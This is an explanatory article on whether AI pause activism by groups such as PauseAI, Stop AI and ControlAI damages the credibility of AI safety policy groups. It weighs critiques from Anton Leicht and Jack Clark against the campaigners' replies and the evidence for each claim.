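# Does AI pause activism damage the credibility of AI safety policy?

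## Who the pause campaigners and the policy groups are

AI pause activism is public campaigning, through protests, petitions and lobbying legislators, for a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. It began in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. An older group, the governance side, works on the same dangers from think tanks, fellowships, foundations and the policy teams of AI companies, and seeks safety rules through expert advice and negotiation. Some people in this group say the campaigners have damaged the group's credibility, making officials less willing to meet its members, believe them or act on their advice. The campaigners answer that speaking plainly has helped gain access to officials.

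Both camps take seriously an extinction risk from AI, meaning the possibility that advanced systems kill all or nearly all people. Many members of both came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. EA donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. The two camps disagree about how much to demand and how loudly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, calls the older method the "inside game", in which safety advocates take jobs in AI laboratories, government and think tanks and argue for caution there. The outside game is pressure from the public.

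### The three texts of spring 2023

Much of the argument goes back to three texts that appeared within ten weeks of each other. The earliest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check.

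Much of the rest of the letter could have come from a policy institute. The signatories wanted new regulatory agencies for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, a certification system, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They warned of "loss of control of our civilization" but did not use the word "extinction" in the main text. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Within days the organisers had to explain, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that they did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market.

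Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superhuman AI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved.

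His critics mostly quote the passage on enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a computing cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for violence or nuclear attack. In notes dated 30 and 31 March, he explained that he meant lawful force by states, the kind that backs any law or treaty, and not private violence. He said the nuclear risk was that the other country might respond to a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, and that he opposed using them first.

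The original wording supports his reading, but it is still a proposal to bomb a country that never signed the treaty. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the proposal.

The last of the three texts is a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced on 30 May. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, but the sentence proposes no policy. They include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as well as a former president of Estonia and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement's purpose, according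 to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was to "open up discussion" and to show experts how many of their colleagues took the most severe risks seriously.

### The campaign groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman's (2026) profile in *Fortune*, reports that the Future of Life Institute's letter inspired the group's name and that the institute has since become its largest single funder. A handful of people came to the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By mid-2026 the group had national chapters in more than fifteen countries and a paid executive team, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, give those figures in a fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

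PauseAI wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty, and does not ask any country to stop alone. Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe that they would give up if a better one appeared, and say they organise around it because a movement needs one clear demand. The group forbids its members to break the law. It marches, runs a tool that lets supporters email a representative in under a minute, and in February 2026 held a conference at the European Parliament that eight MEPs attended.

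Da Rui and Fournes put the group's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, said it needed $300,000 a year to survive, and expected its money to run out in October 2026. The British chapter had funds only to the middle of 2026 when a member wrote *One year of PauseAI UK*.

Public interest then grew much faster than the budget. The British chapter's first protest, in 2023, drew two people. Its London march in February 2026, organised with groups concerned about present-day harms, drew about 300, and PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest up to then. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put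 attendance at the rally of 21 November at around 1,000, while *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, gave only "hundreds". Even the higher number is small for a London demonstration. Four days after the rally, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were still "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field.

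PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, and had three employees in mid-2026. It demands a pause on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, until it is safe to proceed. Its volunteers hold local events and visit the offices of members of Congress, and it too uses only lawful methods. Its tone is harsher, and Elmore publicly rebukes safety advocates who work for AI companies or associate with people who do. In the comments under da Rui and Fournes's appeal, Dave Kasten complained that she had personally attacked him and staff of a safety group that lobbies Congress, and that this made cooperation hard. A colleague of Elmore's replied that people who join AI companies hear almost nothing but praise and should hear the opposite view. Another commenter said the public would keep treating the two PauseAIs as one organisation, whatever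 disclaimers they issued, unless one of them changed its name.

Stop AI split from PauseAI over lawbreaking. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had taken part in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". They launched Stop AI in 2024 and aimed its protests at OpenAI in San Francisco. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in December 2025 he was jailed for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. The group seeks a permanent ban rather than the pause PauseAI wants. It removed both founders in 2025. In April 2026 it had five co-leaders, who said they were committed to strict nonviolence and were still organising protests at the laboratories.

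ControlAI, a non-profit headquartered in London, also fears that AI could cause human extinction. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. It mainly briefs legislators in individual meetings and does not rely on protest. Da Rui and Fournes class it as a "reformer", a group that works through institutions and drafts policy. They see PauseAI's role as supplying the voters who make such briefings effective.

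By late 2026 other groups were also demanding a halt. On 20 October a coalition held a walkout across the United States to "Freeze AI Now". The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among the partners. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the San Francisco marchers went to OpenAI's headquarters and that they also wanted Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully.

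### The governance side

On the governance side, research institutes in Washington, London and Brussels write proposals for officials, and the large AI companies employ policy staff who negotiate with the same officials. This side has no membership and holds no marches. Its best-known funder is the foundation Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has received grants from the foundation, pays for people with technical knowledge to spend a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Both organizations drew hostile press coverage in 2023.

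These people typically ask for measures that would let development continue. They want developers or government bodies to test new models for dangerous abilities, often by "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also want transparency rules that require companies to publish how they manage severe risks, and incident reporting rules that require them to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong. Transformer credits the inside game with the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, with Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models, and with parts of the European Union's AI Act. By late 2025, President Trump had rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

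Some safety advocates have since turned to election funding, a method that fits neither camp well. During the 2026 American midterm campaign, they raised money for super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. By October these super PACs had become "a major funding force", according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

The camps overlap in other ways too. The Future of Life Institute funds street campaigning and also publishes detailed regulatory proposals. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Anthropic, whose policy staff are on the governance side by any definition, said in 2026 that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as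 did an American teachers' union and a congress of Christian leaders.

### "Doomers", and three things the charge runs together

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. In the 2000s, people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society called themselves doomers, and around 2018 the word became the name of an internet cartoon of a despairing young man. Opponents of AI safety rules took it up as the argument over AI grew. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, called Yudkowsky a doomer when she spoke to Goldman. The label fits him, since he wrote in 2023 that he expected everyone to die. It fits Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, much less well. He told Foot that he thought people would see the danger and stop, so humanity would not go extinct. Da Rui and Fournes think the "doomer caricature"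 makes it socially harder for people to admit they are worried.

Pause activism usually combines protest, warnings of extinction, and demands for policies far beyond anything now in force, such as a global halt or a treaty banning superintelligence. The label makes these three things easy to conflate, but many people take up only one or two of them.

| Group or text | Protest | Extinction talk | Maximal demand |
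|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky's article, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes, a worldwide ban backed by force |
| PauseAI | Yes, lawful only | Yes | Yes, a pause by treaty |
| Stop AI | Yes, including lawbreaking | Yes | Yes, a permanent ban |
| ControlAI | Not its main method | Yes | Yes, a ban on superintelligence |
| Pull The Plug | Yes | No | No |

Pull The Plug is a British group that led hundreds of people through London on 5 December 2026 with the climate campaigners Extinction Rebellion. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* objects to surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and the environmental cost of data centres, and calls for regulation and democratic oversight.

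Former senior government officials, as well as street protesters, have also backed maximal demands. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Turning Point USA, a conservative activist organisation, noted at the time that the signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. More than 134,000 people have since signed.

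Anyone who claims that pause activism damages credibility therefore needs to say what about it causes the damage. If marches put officials off, Pull The Plug should do as much harm as PauseAI. If talk of extinction puts them off, the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement share the blame with the activists. If the size of the demand puts them off, ControlAI's quiet briefings carry the same risk as a rally, and policy groups would gain little from asking the campaigners to stop demonstrating.

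## The case that pause activism costs safety policy its credibility

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, has made this case most fully. His September 2025 essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued that safety advocates should not try to build a popular movement at all. Advocates had won little for some time, and a growing number had concluded that politicians would act only if voters pushed them. PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind had just made national headlines in Britain. A well-known training programme for safety researchers had begun steering recruits towards movement-building. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares were about to publish a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leicht expected these efforts to do more harm than good.

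### Leicht's argument

Leicht's main worry is that a movement exposes reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". This could happen even if the protesters are sensible people, because the argument depends only on how they are perceived. Few outsiders know the expert debate about AI safety or its history, so a protest on the news may be all they learn about the field. Leicht's precedent is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor whose business collapsed in 2022 amid fraud. He wrote that AI safety suffered for that, and that visible protests usually get more coverage. The comparison is doubtful, because Bankman-Fried's fall was front-page news for months, while AI safety protests were still tiny when Leicht was writing.

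Opponents make the association worse. Leicht thinks any movement gives them "ammunition", because organisers must ally with people who have other aims, some members will hold extreme views and some speakers will get carried away. Industry lobbyists can then blame the policy institutes for each misstep, more easily if the same donors fund both the movement and the institutes.

Leicht also fears that organised support will look like astroturfing, which is support paid for or arranged to look spontaneous. His example is the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a proposed ban on state AI laws. Senators took the opposition to be real, he argued, because it reached them through populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety donors had spent the previous year organising those conservatives, the ban's supporters could have dismissed their anger as manufactured.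 In Leicht's account, politicians care little about the votes of 5,000 activists but treat them as a sign of a far larger public mood, and they stop doing so once they learn that somebody recruited the activists for that purpose.

The essay also argues that AI safety is hard to turn into demands for a movement. Nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe, and the best guess changes as the technology does. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, would have been defending an unworkable demand by 2025. Experts can drop such a demand quickly, but volunteers who have marched for it will feel betrayed and may split into factions. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see the number of deaths and judge what was working, but no such number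 exists for the risk of extinction. The measures that policy groups were pursuing, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, are too dull to bring people out to march.

Leicht contrasts this with the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives because its one demand never changed. He adds that its supporters could not easily be redirected to another cause. One reader pointed out that much of the same coalition had since regrouped under the same leader around migration and the claim that elites had thwarted Brexit. A movement may therefore be able to change its demands, though the reader doubted that expanding this way produces good policy.

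Leicht also argues that other causes may take over the pause movement. Arguments about losing control of AI are complicated and have never caught on as a political platform, so organisers will recruit through fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies, which are easier to explain. A politician facing a crowd that wants "AI regulation" can then satisfy it with a law that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

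Leicht acknowledges that much of the research on environmental protest suggests loud activist groups can benefit moderate ones, provided that people see the two as clearly distinct. He thinks AI safety cannot meet that condition if its own donors and institutions foster the activist movement. He therefore wants funders to dissociate themselves from movement-building, and policy organisations to stay away from protests and book launches. He would prefer many narrow groups, each speaking for a real constituency, to one broad movement. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual abuse images of children. In reply to a reader, he said he did not object to ordinary people taking up the subject, only to strategists cultivating them.

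This argument only partly fits PauseAI. The funding link he worries about exists, since the Future of Life Institute funds both street campaigning and policy work. But PauseAI's small budget makes it a poor example of a movement bought by rich donors, and its surge of recruits in September 2026 followed alarming news. Its leaders half agree with him about inflexible demands. They would trade the pause for something better, but they still organise around a single demand.

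### Jack Clark on talking to officials about the end of the world

Leicht writes as an analyst, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, deals with officials directly. He has testified before Congress and took part in the international AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. In *Import AI 410*, an April issue of his newsletter, Clark (2025) imagined a policymaker's day. The policymaker faces a land war in Europe, upheaval in world trade, a looming clash between the United States and China, and a classified briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD says that "something akin to god is coming in two years" and that everyone will die unless the government acts. Clark wrote that people who believe this often fail to recognise "how completely crazy they sound".

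A policymaker who takes the visiting advocate seriously has a difficult job. Some experts dismiss AI as hype, some oppose any regulation, and some expect human extinction. Export controls anger a large industry and a foreign power. A new government institute takes staff and money from other deserving causes. Voluntary commitments require negotiating with companies that know far more than the government does, and critics will call the result a sell-out. New laws use up political favours and create enemies for years. If all these measures work, they prevent a disaster that most voters never expected, and the advocate returns to say that they were the minimum steps and have bought only a little time.

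Clark said he was not criticising people in AI policy who believe in superintelligence. His sketch supports one part of the charge by showing why a busy official might want to end such a conversation. But the visitor in the sketch is a polite person with a doctorate and an appointment, not a protester. If Clark is right, talk of extinction strains an official's patience wherever it comes up, including in the private briefings that policy groups prefer.

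A month earlier, in *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) separated measures that are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, such as independent testing bodies, from measures that would look like mistakes if it arrived late. He put loudly dramatising a particular danger in the second group, because if the danger does not materialise, the person who warned of it looks alarmist and officials pay less attention to later warnings. He also put compulsory testing of models before release in that group. He thought the fight over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had previewed the backlash such a requirement could provoke. Governance advocates commonly ask for compulsory testing, so on Clark's account moderate proposals can provoke a backlash too.

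Clark had a similar experience at OpenAI in 2019, when the company at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Some critics saw this as a marketing trick, and others thought young people were making claims about a world they did not understand. In an essay cited in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark found that the misuses OpenAI predicted did occur, but much later, with better systems, and with less effect than the company had feared. He suspected that the restriction had encouraged other groups to build and release similar models, partly to prove OpenAI wrong.

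Clark took this as a lesson about overreach. A passage that a LessWrong user reposted as *gpt2 five years on* lists ideas with which he was "increasingly at odds", including licences for AI developers, restrictions on openly released models, and a temporary worldwide shutdown of AI development. He wrote that people who think they are fighting for the human race do not want to compromise, and that they overlook how unpopular their ideas are and how much opposition they will provoke. Leicht makes a similar charge, but Clark aims his at people in policy circles, where most of the ideas on his list came from. Unlike Leicht, Clark works for a company that licences and testing rules would bind.

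Clark is also hard to cite against the pause campaigners because he has praised some of them. Two issues of the newsletter later, in *Import AI 377*, he congratulated Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on a strategy document whose declared aim is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. He called it admirable to state a position so directly. He wrote that MIRI's staff had thought about the subject for decades, unlike the many people in AI policy who make overconfident statements after little thought. Clark has since urged people in AI to tell far more of the public what worries them, and then to listen. He objects to confidence without evidence, a fault that white papers can have as easily as protest speeches.

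### Complaints from inside the safety community

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from members of the EA and AI safety communities, who do not claim to speak for any official. On EA discussion boards, they have called PauseAI's protests juvenile and unserious, citing chants that particular AI companies "suck" and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are "reckless". They expect bystanders who know little about AI to find the cause ridiculous. One critic first said that protesters had called executives evil, but conceded after checking a video that the chants were milder. Another complaint is that PauseAI copies the climate movement without having a similar scientific consensus behind it, so a blockade over extinction only reinforces the stereotype of activists as doomsayers.

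Someone defending these critics compared AI policy to a professional football match in which a beginner has wandered onto the pitch. The beginner makes the professionals look worse to the other side, and they have to spend energy guarding against the beginner's well-meant mistakes. A lobbyist might plausibly feel this way when an official asks about last week's protest. Another participant objected that none of the professionals was even trying to score, and someone replied that this was completely false but that they could not say more. When policy work is confidential, it is hard for outsiders to check whether activism has damaged it.

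A researcher then at OpenAI feared instead that pause campaigning would change the safety community's culture until its members opposed the most productive research available, as some environmentalists came to oppose nuclear power and carbon capture. His concern was damage to the community's own thinking, which could happen even if officials still trusted the field completely. He did not ask the campaigners to stop, and he thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable.

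Most of the LessWrong post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that advocates do harm when they leave out extinction. Critics of pause campaigning sometimes cite the post, though this is nearly the opposite of what its title suggests. It argues that legislators who hear only about bioweapons or misuse will write rules against those things, companies will solve those problems and carry on, and advocates will then have to explain why they never mentioned their real fear. It also presents extinction as the reason a busy politician has to listen.

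One point in the post does support the charge. The writer found an advocacy group's web page that predicted bad actors would probably use AI to hack almost everything, shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. If an official had shown the page to a cybersecurity specialist, the specialist would have said that its writers did not know what they were talking about. The group changed the page after the writer complained. This worry is narrower and more practical than Leicht's, because the group risked its credibility by making a claim an expert could see was wrong, not by being loud or radical. A think tank can make the same mistake. The writer has since changed some of the views in the post.

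People who favour a pause know these arguments well. *Explaining the Joke*, which defends a pause, fairly restates two of them. The first is that strong demands made before any crisis may lead people to dismiss AI safety as alarmist. The second is that campaigners without expertise may blur the message or give the wrong reasons for a pause.

### How an opponent used Yudkowsky's article

What happened to Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article most clearly shows what Leicht means by "ammunition". Ten weeks later, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In a conversation about the essay, which a16z re-released as *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argued for open markets over regulation and called fears of existential catastrophe misplaced.

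In the essay, Andreessen criticises the people who hold those fears as well as their reasons. He calls the sincere believers "Baptists", after the religious campaigners who wanted alcohol banned in the United States. He describes their position as unscientific, extreme and "already calling for physical violence", and says that this entitles him to question their motives. A later summary of the essay, Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), describes the whole "AI safety" movement as turning into a "millenarian apocalypse cult" that believes in airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war.

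Yudkowsky had proposed that states enforce a treaty, and he quickly clarified this when readers misunderstood him. The version that reached Aktagon's readers left out the treaty, the states and his clarification, and it presented one man's proposal as the belief of a whole movement. That movement would have included many researchers who had asked only for safety tests.

So the mechanism is real, but street activists had little to do with it in this case. The words came from a magazine article, and PauseAI was only a few weeks old when Andreessen's essay appeared. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*), so he was attacking people who, in his view, already had the capital's attention. His essay cannot show whether any official thought less of a policy institute after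 reading it.

### Four claims inside the charge

The charge is persuasive partly because it combines several claims as if they were one. Each could be true while the next is false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Officials find pause activists extreme | Officials or their staff describing what they saw or heard, and how they reacted |
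| They attribute this to the whole field of AI safety | Officials who mixed up a policy group with a campaign, or blamed one for the other |
| They discount moderate proposals as a result | The same proposal doing worse after a protest, or doing worse when it comes from groups with ties to activists |
| Policy ends up worse than it would have been without the activism | A lost policy whose loss other causes cannot explain, after counting anything the activists helped to win |

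The critics give little evidence for their claim that officials find the activists extreme. Leicht names no official who has complained about a protest. Clark's policymaker is imaginary, though Clark draws on long experience, and the forum critics describe their own reactions to the chants. The claim is still easy to believe, at least for 2023 to 2025. Since then, protesters' fears have become harder to treat as eccentric. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the AI companies' own warnings have become more dire and now include proposals to coordinate a slowdown. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Officials can still find a march off-putting, but chief executives now express the same concerns as the protesters.

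There is more evidence that a bad image spreads through the field. Bankman-Fried's disgrace hurt the reputations of people who had nothing to do with his business, and Andreessen's attack included people who had never called for an airstrike. In 2026, commentators still treated the field as a single group. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagined a world in which drone safety belonged to recent graduates and "oddball drone bloggers with creative facial hair", all worrying about superintelligent dogs that learn to fly drones. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, wrote that practically the entire AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning, with Yudkowsky as a central figure.

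Greenwood's joke is about people paid to research AI safety, and Karpf was answering an alarm raised by someone inside the industry. Neither writer is an official, and neither was reacting to a protest. The field's experts seem able to get a reputation for strangeness through their own beliefs, friends and donors, and they would keep that reputation even if PauseAI closed.

Leicht has one direct piece of evidence that officials discount moderate advice. He reports that senior officials in the Trump administration keep "a watchful eye" on AI safety funding and readily dismiss much of the advice they can connect to the field's major donors. He does not name the officials or describe a particular case, but this is what credibility damage would look like. However, the donors' money triggers the suspicion, so an institute that depends on their grants would face it even if nobody had ever protested.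 Leicht fears that officials will extend this suspicion to all public support, but that is a prediction. None of the critics compares how officials received the same proposal from a group with activist ties and from a group without them.

The claim about policy outcomes has the least support, and Leicht himself supplies much of the case against it. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, an essay from earlier in 2025, he tried to explain why safety advocates had lost ground since 2023. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met several safety advocates and later founded a safety institute and hosted a summit. Two years later politicians believed they understood the subject. Republicans associated safety rules with President Biden, and an aide could find out in one search which side an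 expert had taken on SB 1047. Voters told pollsters they supported regulation but ranked it far below other concerns. The proposals also required a lot of money and many political favours.

In that essay, Leicht mentioned activists only in passing. He wrote that the few attempts to reach the general public had either backfired or come from "fringe actors" who could not keep to a coherent message, but he gave no example of a policy lost as a result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered another explanation in June 2026. He wrote that before AI's large effects were visible, it looked to most policymakers like a new consumer app or a cryptocurrency, and they saw no reason not to leave it alone. Partisanship, cost and disbelief would all have held safety policy back without pause activism, so anyone who blames the activists has to show what further harm they did.

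The outcome of the one legislative fight that Leicht examines closely doesn't fit his argument. PauseAI joined the campaign against the ban on state AI laws, and the ban failed. In a footnote, he explains that the ban's supporters could not discredit the opposition as astroturfing because PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside the push that Bannon led. He may well be right, which would mean that the activists were too small in 2025 to do the damage he describes, and that the damage should start to show as they grow. By late 2026, PauseAI had grown into something much closer to the movement he had warned against.

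## The pause campaigners' answer

Pause campaigners answer the charge with several independent arguments. Most deny that talk of extinction puts officials off in the way Leicht and Clark expect. Some grant that blunt speech does some harm but hold that caution does more.

### Officials have not heard the case

Gabriel Alfour designed ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign to brief legislators one by one on extinction risk. In February 2026 he argued that most lawmakers, in his experience, have never heard of superintelligence or of AI that could improve itself. He said policy groups mistakenly act as if politicians knew the case and remained unpersuaded, so they guard their respectability and stay inside the Overton window, the range of proposals that politicians can voice without seeming extreme. In his view, the hard part is getting lawmakers' attention, informing them and finding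 something they can do. Persuading them is the easiest step, he says, because they want to stay alive like everyone else.

Before the campaign began, experts warned ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction or binding regulation, and some recommended sticking to current issues. ControlAI went ahead, and by February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and counted 112 supporters. Alfour thinks this proved the experts wrong. He also thinks their mistake was convenient for them, because it let them feel professional, avoid an awkward subject and stay on good terms with friends at AI companies.

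Critics who replied to Alfour online doubted that the numbers meant much. One picked five signatories at random, searched for what they had said about AI, and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes and the climate impact of data centres. Another thought attention might be enough to get a politician to sign a vague statement, but that a law costing companies a lot of money would need politicians who shared the campaigners' worldview. Alfour replied that he wants a series of public acts, each harder than the last, and pointed to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

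Each side is partly right in this factual dispute. The experts predicted that politicians would refuse to engage with the subject, and many did not refuse. But a politician risks little by signing, so a signature is weak evidence of how he or she would vote on a bill. ControlAI also works mainly through private meetings, so its results are a poor guide to how the same lawmakers would react to a march.

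### Caution sounds insincere

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks officials notice when advocates ask for far less than their fears would justify. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people who believed AI was about to kill everyone would hardly ask companies to file annual reports, and that the mismatch looks "fishy". Soares had urged the drafters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to name the threat of extinction openly. One of them took the veto as proof that the bill should have been milder. Soares noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were attacking AI regulation as a handicap against China or a favour to established companies, the kind of objections people make to regulating an ordinary industry. He admits that the episode is consistent with both interpretations.

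His other evidence comes from private conversations. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence could wipe everyone out and that this might start within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

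Most elected officials declined to comment on the book. Some praised it privately, but at the time Soares was writing, no member of Congress would do so publicly. He takes the private praise as a sign that people are ready for plain speech. But the public silence suggests that even politicians who liked the book thought it risky to be linked to it, which is close to what Leicht fears.

In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a critic asked whose mind a tougher SB 1047 would have changed. The companies and investors who lobbied against the bill would have liked a stronger one even less. Soares recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have shaped his memory. The two therefore roughly agreed on a tougher bill's chances but disagreed about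 what the legislation was for. The critic wanted the protection SB 1047 would have given, while Soares thought politicians learned from it that annual reports could more or less solve the problem.

The same critic attributed almost all of the change of mood in Washington to better AI. Soares replied that staffers had received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American politicians with a new model. He thinks blunt advocates had already made Washington more receptive. The two causes are hard to separate because AI improved during the same years that those advocates were working.

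The two sides disagree less about manners than the word "courage" suggests. Soares uses it to mean naming the main danger plainly, and he thinks an advocate can do so politely, telling a senator that he need not agree and offering to work together where their interests overlap. His critic advised speakers to show that they know which of their claims will sound strange, because listeners who are told that a disputed claim is obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. That advice applies to Clark's earnest visitor with the PhD. Soares also warns against saying that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is tiny. Another commenter said this argument fails because people hear such appeals all the time and have learnt to ignore them.

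### Moderate groups drew the same attacks

Campaigners also say that moderation did not protect the policy groups. Supporters of SB 1047 saw it as a light-touch bill, but the industry fought it anyway. Some people who want a mass movement now call the moderate strategy appeasement.

Events in the autumn of 2026 gave them a better example. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread of warnings that drew more than 173 million views. Figures on the technology industry's political right then began attacking people who warn about AI, calling them doomers, "woke" and effective altruists. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack, all of which rose sharply after Coxon resigned. One was aimed at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do and does not hold marches. Much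 of the material came from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, which reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Johnston sympathises with the people under attack, and he searched for accounts that were already spreading these messages. His collection is good evidence of whom the attackers targeted, but it cannot show how many officials believed the messages. He thinks the campaign was working in many ways.

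Leicht could cite the episode as evidence for his view, because METR suffered just after other people had raised a loud alarm, and the attackers treated everyone who worried about AI as one group. But silence from PauseAI would probably not have protected METR. The alarm came from an Anthropic employee, and Johnston thinks an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the attackers' attention to METR.

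A better reply for the governance side is that the same insults can harm one group more than another. An official who looks into METR will find measurements and may decide that the label does not fit, while one who looks into Stop AI will find a demand for a permanent ban. Opponents may also spend less effort fighting a small rule than a large one, even if they use the same words against both. Counting hostile posts cannot settle these factual questions.

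### Officials who agree still need voters

PauseAI's argument concerns what happens after briefings like ControlAI's. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who listens to an excellent briefing, more or less believes it, and then does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and no voter has written to her about the subject. They say they ran into this problem at their conference in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position but asked for more public support.

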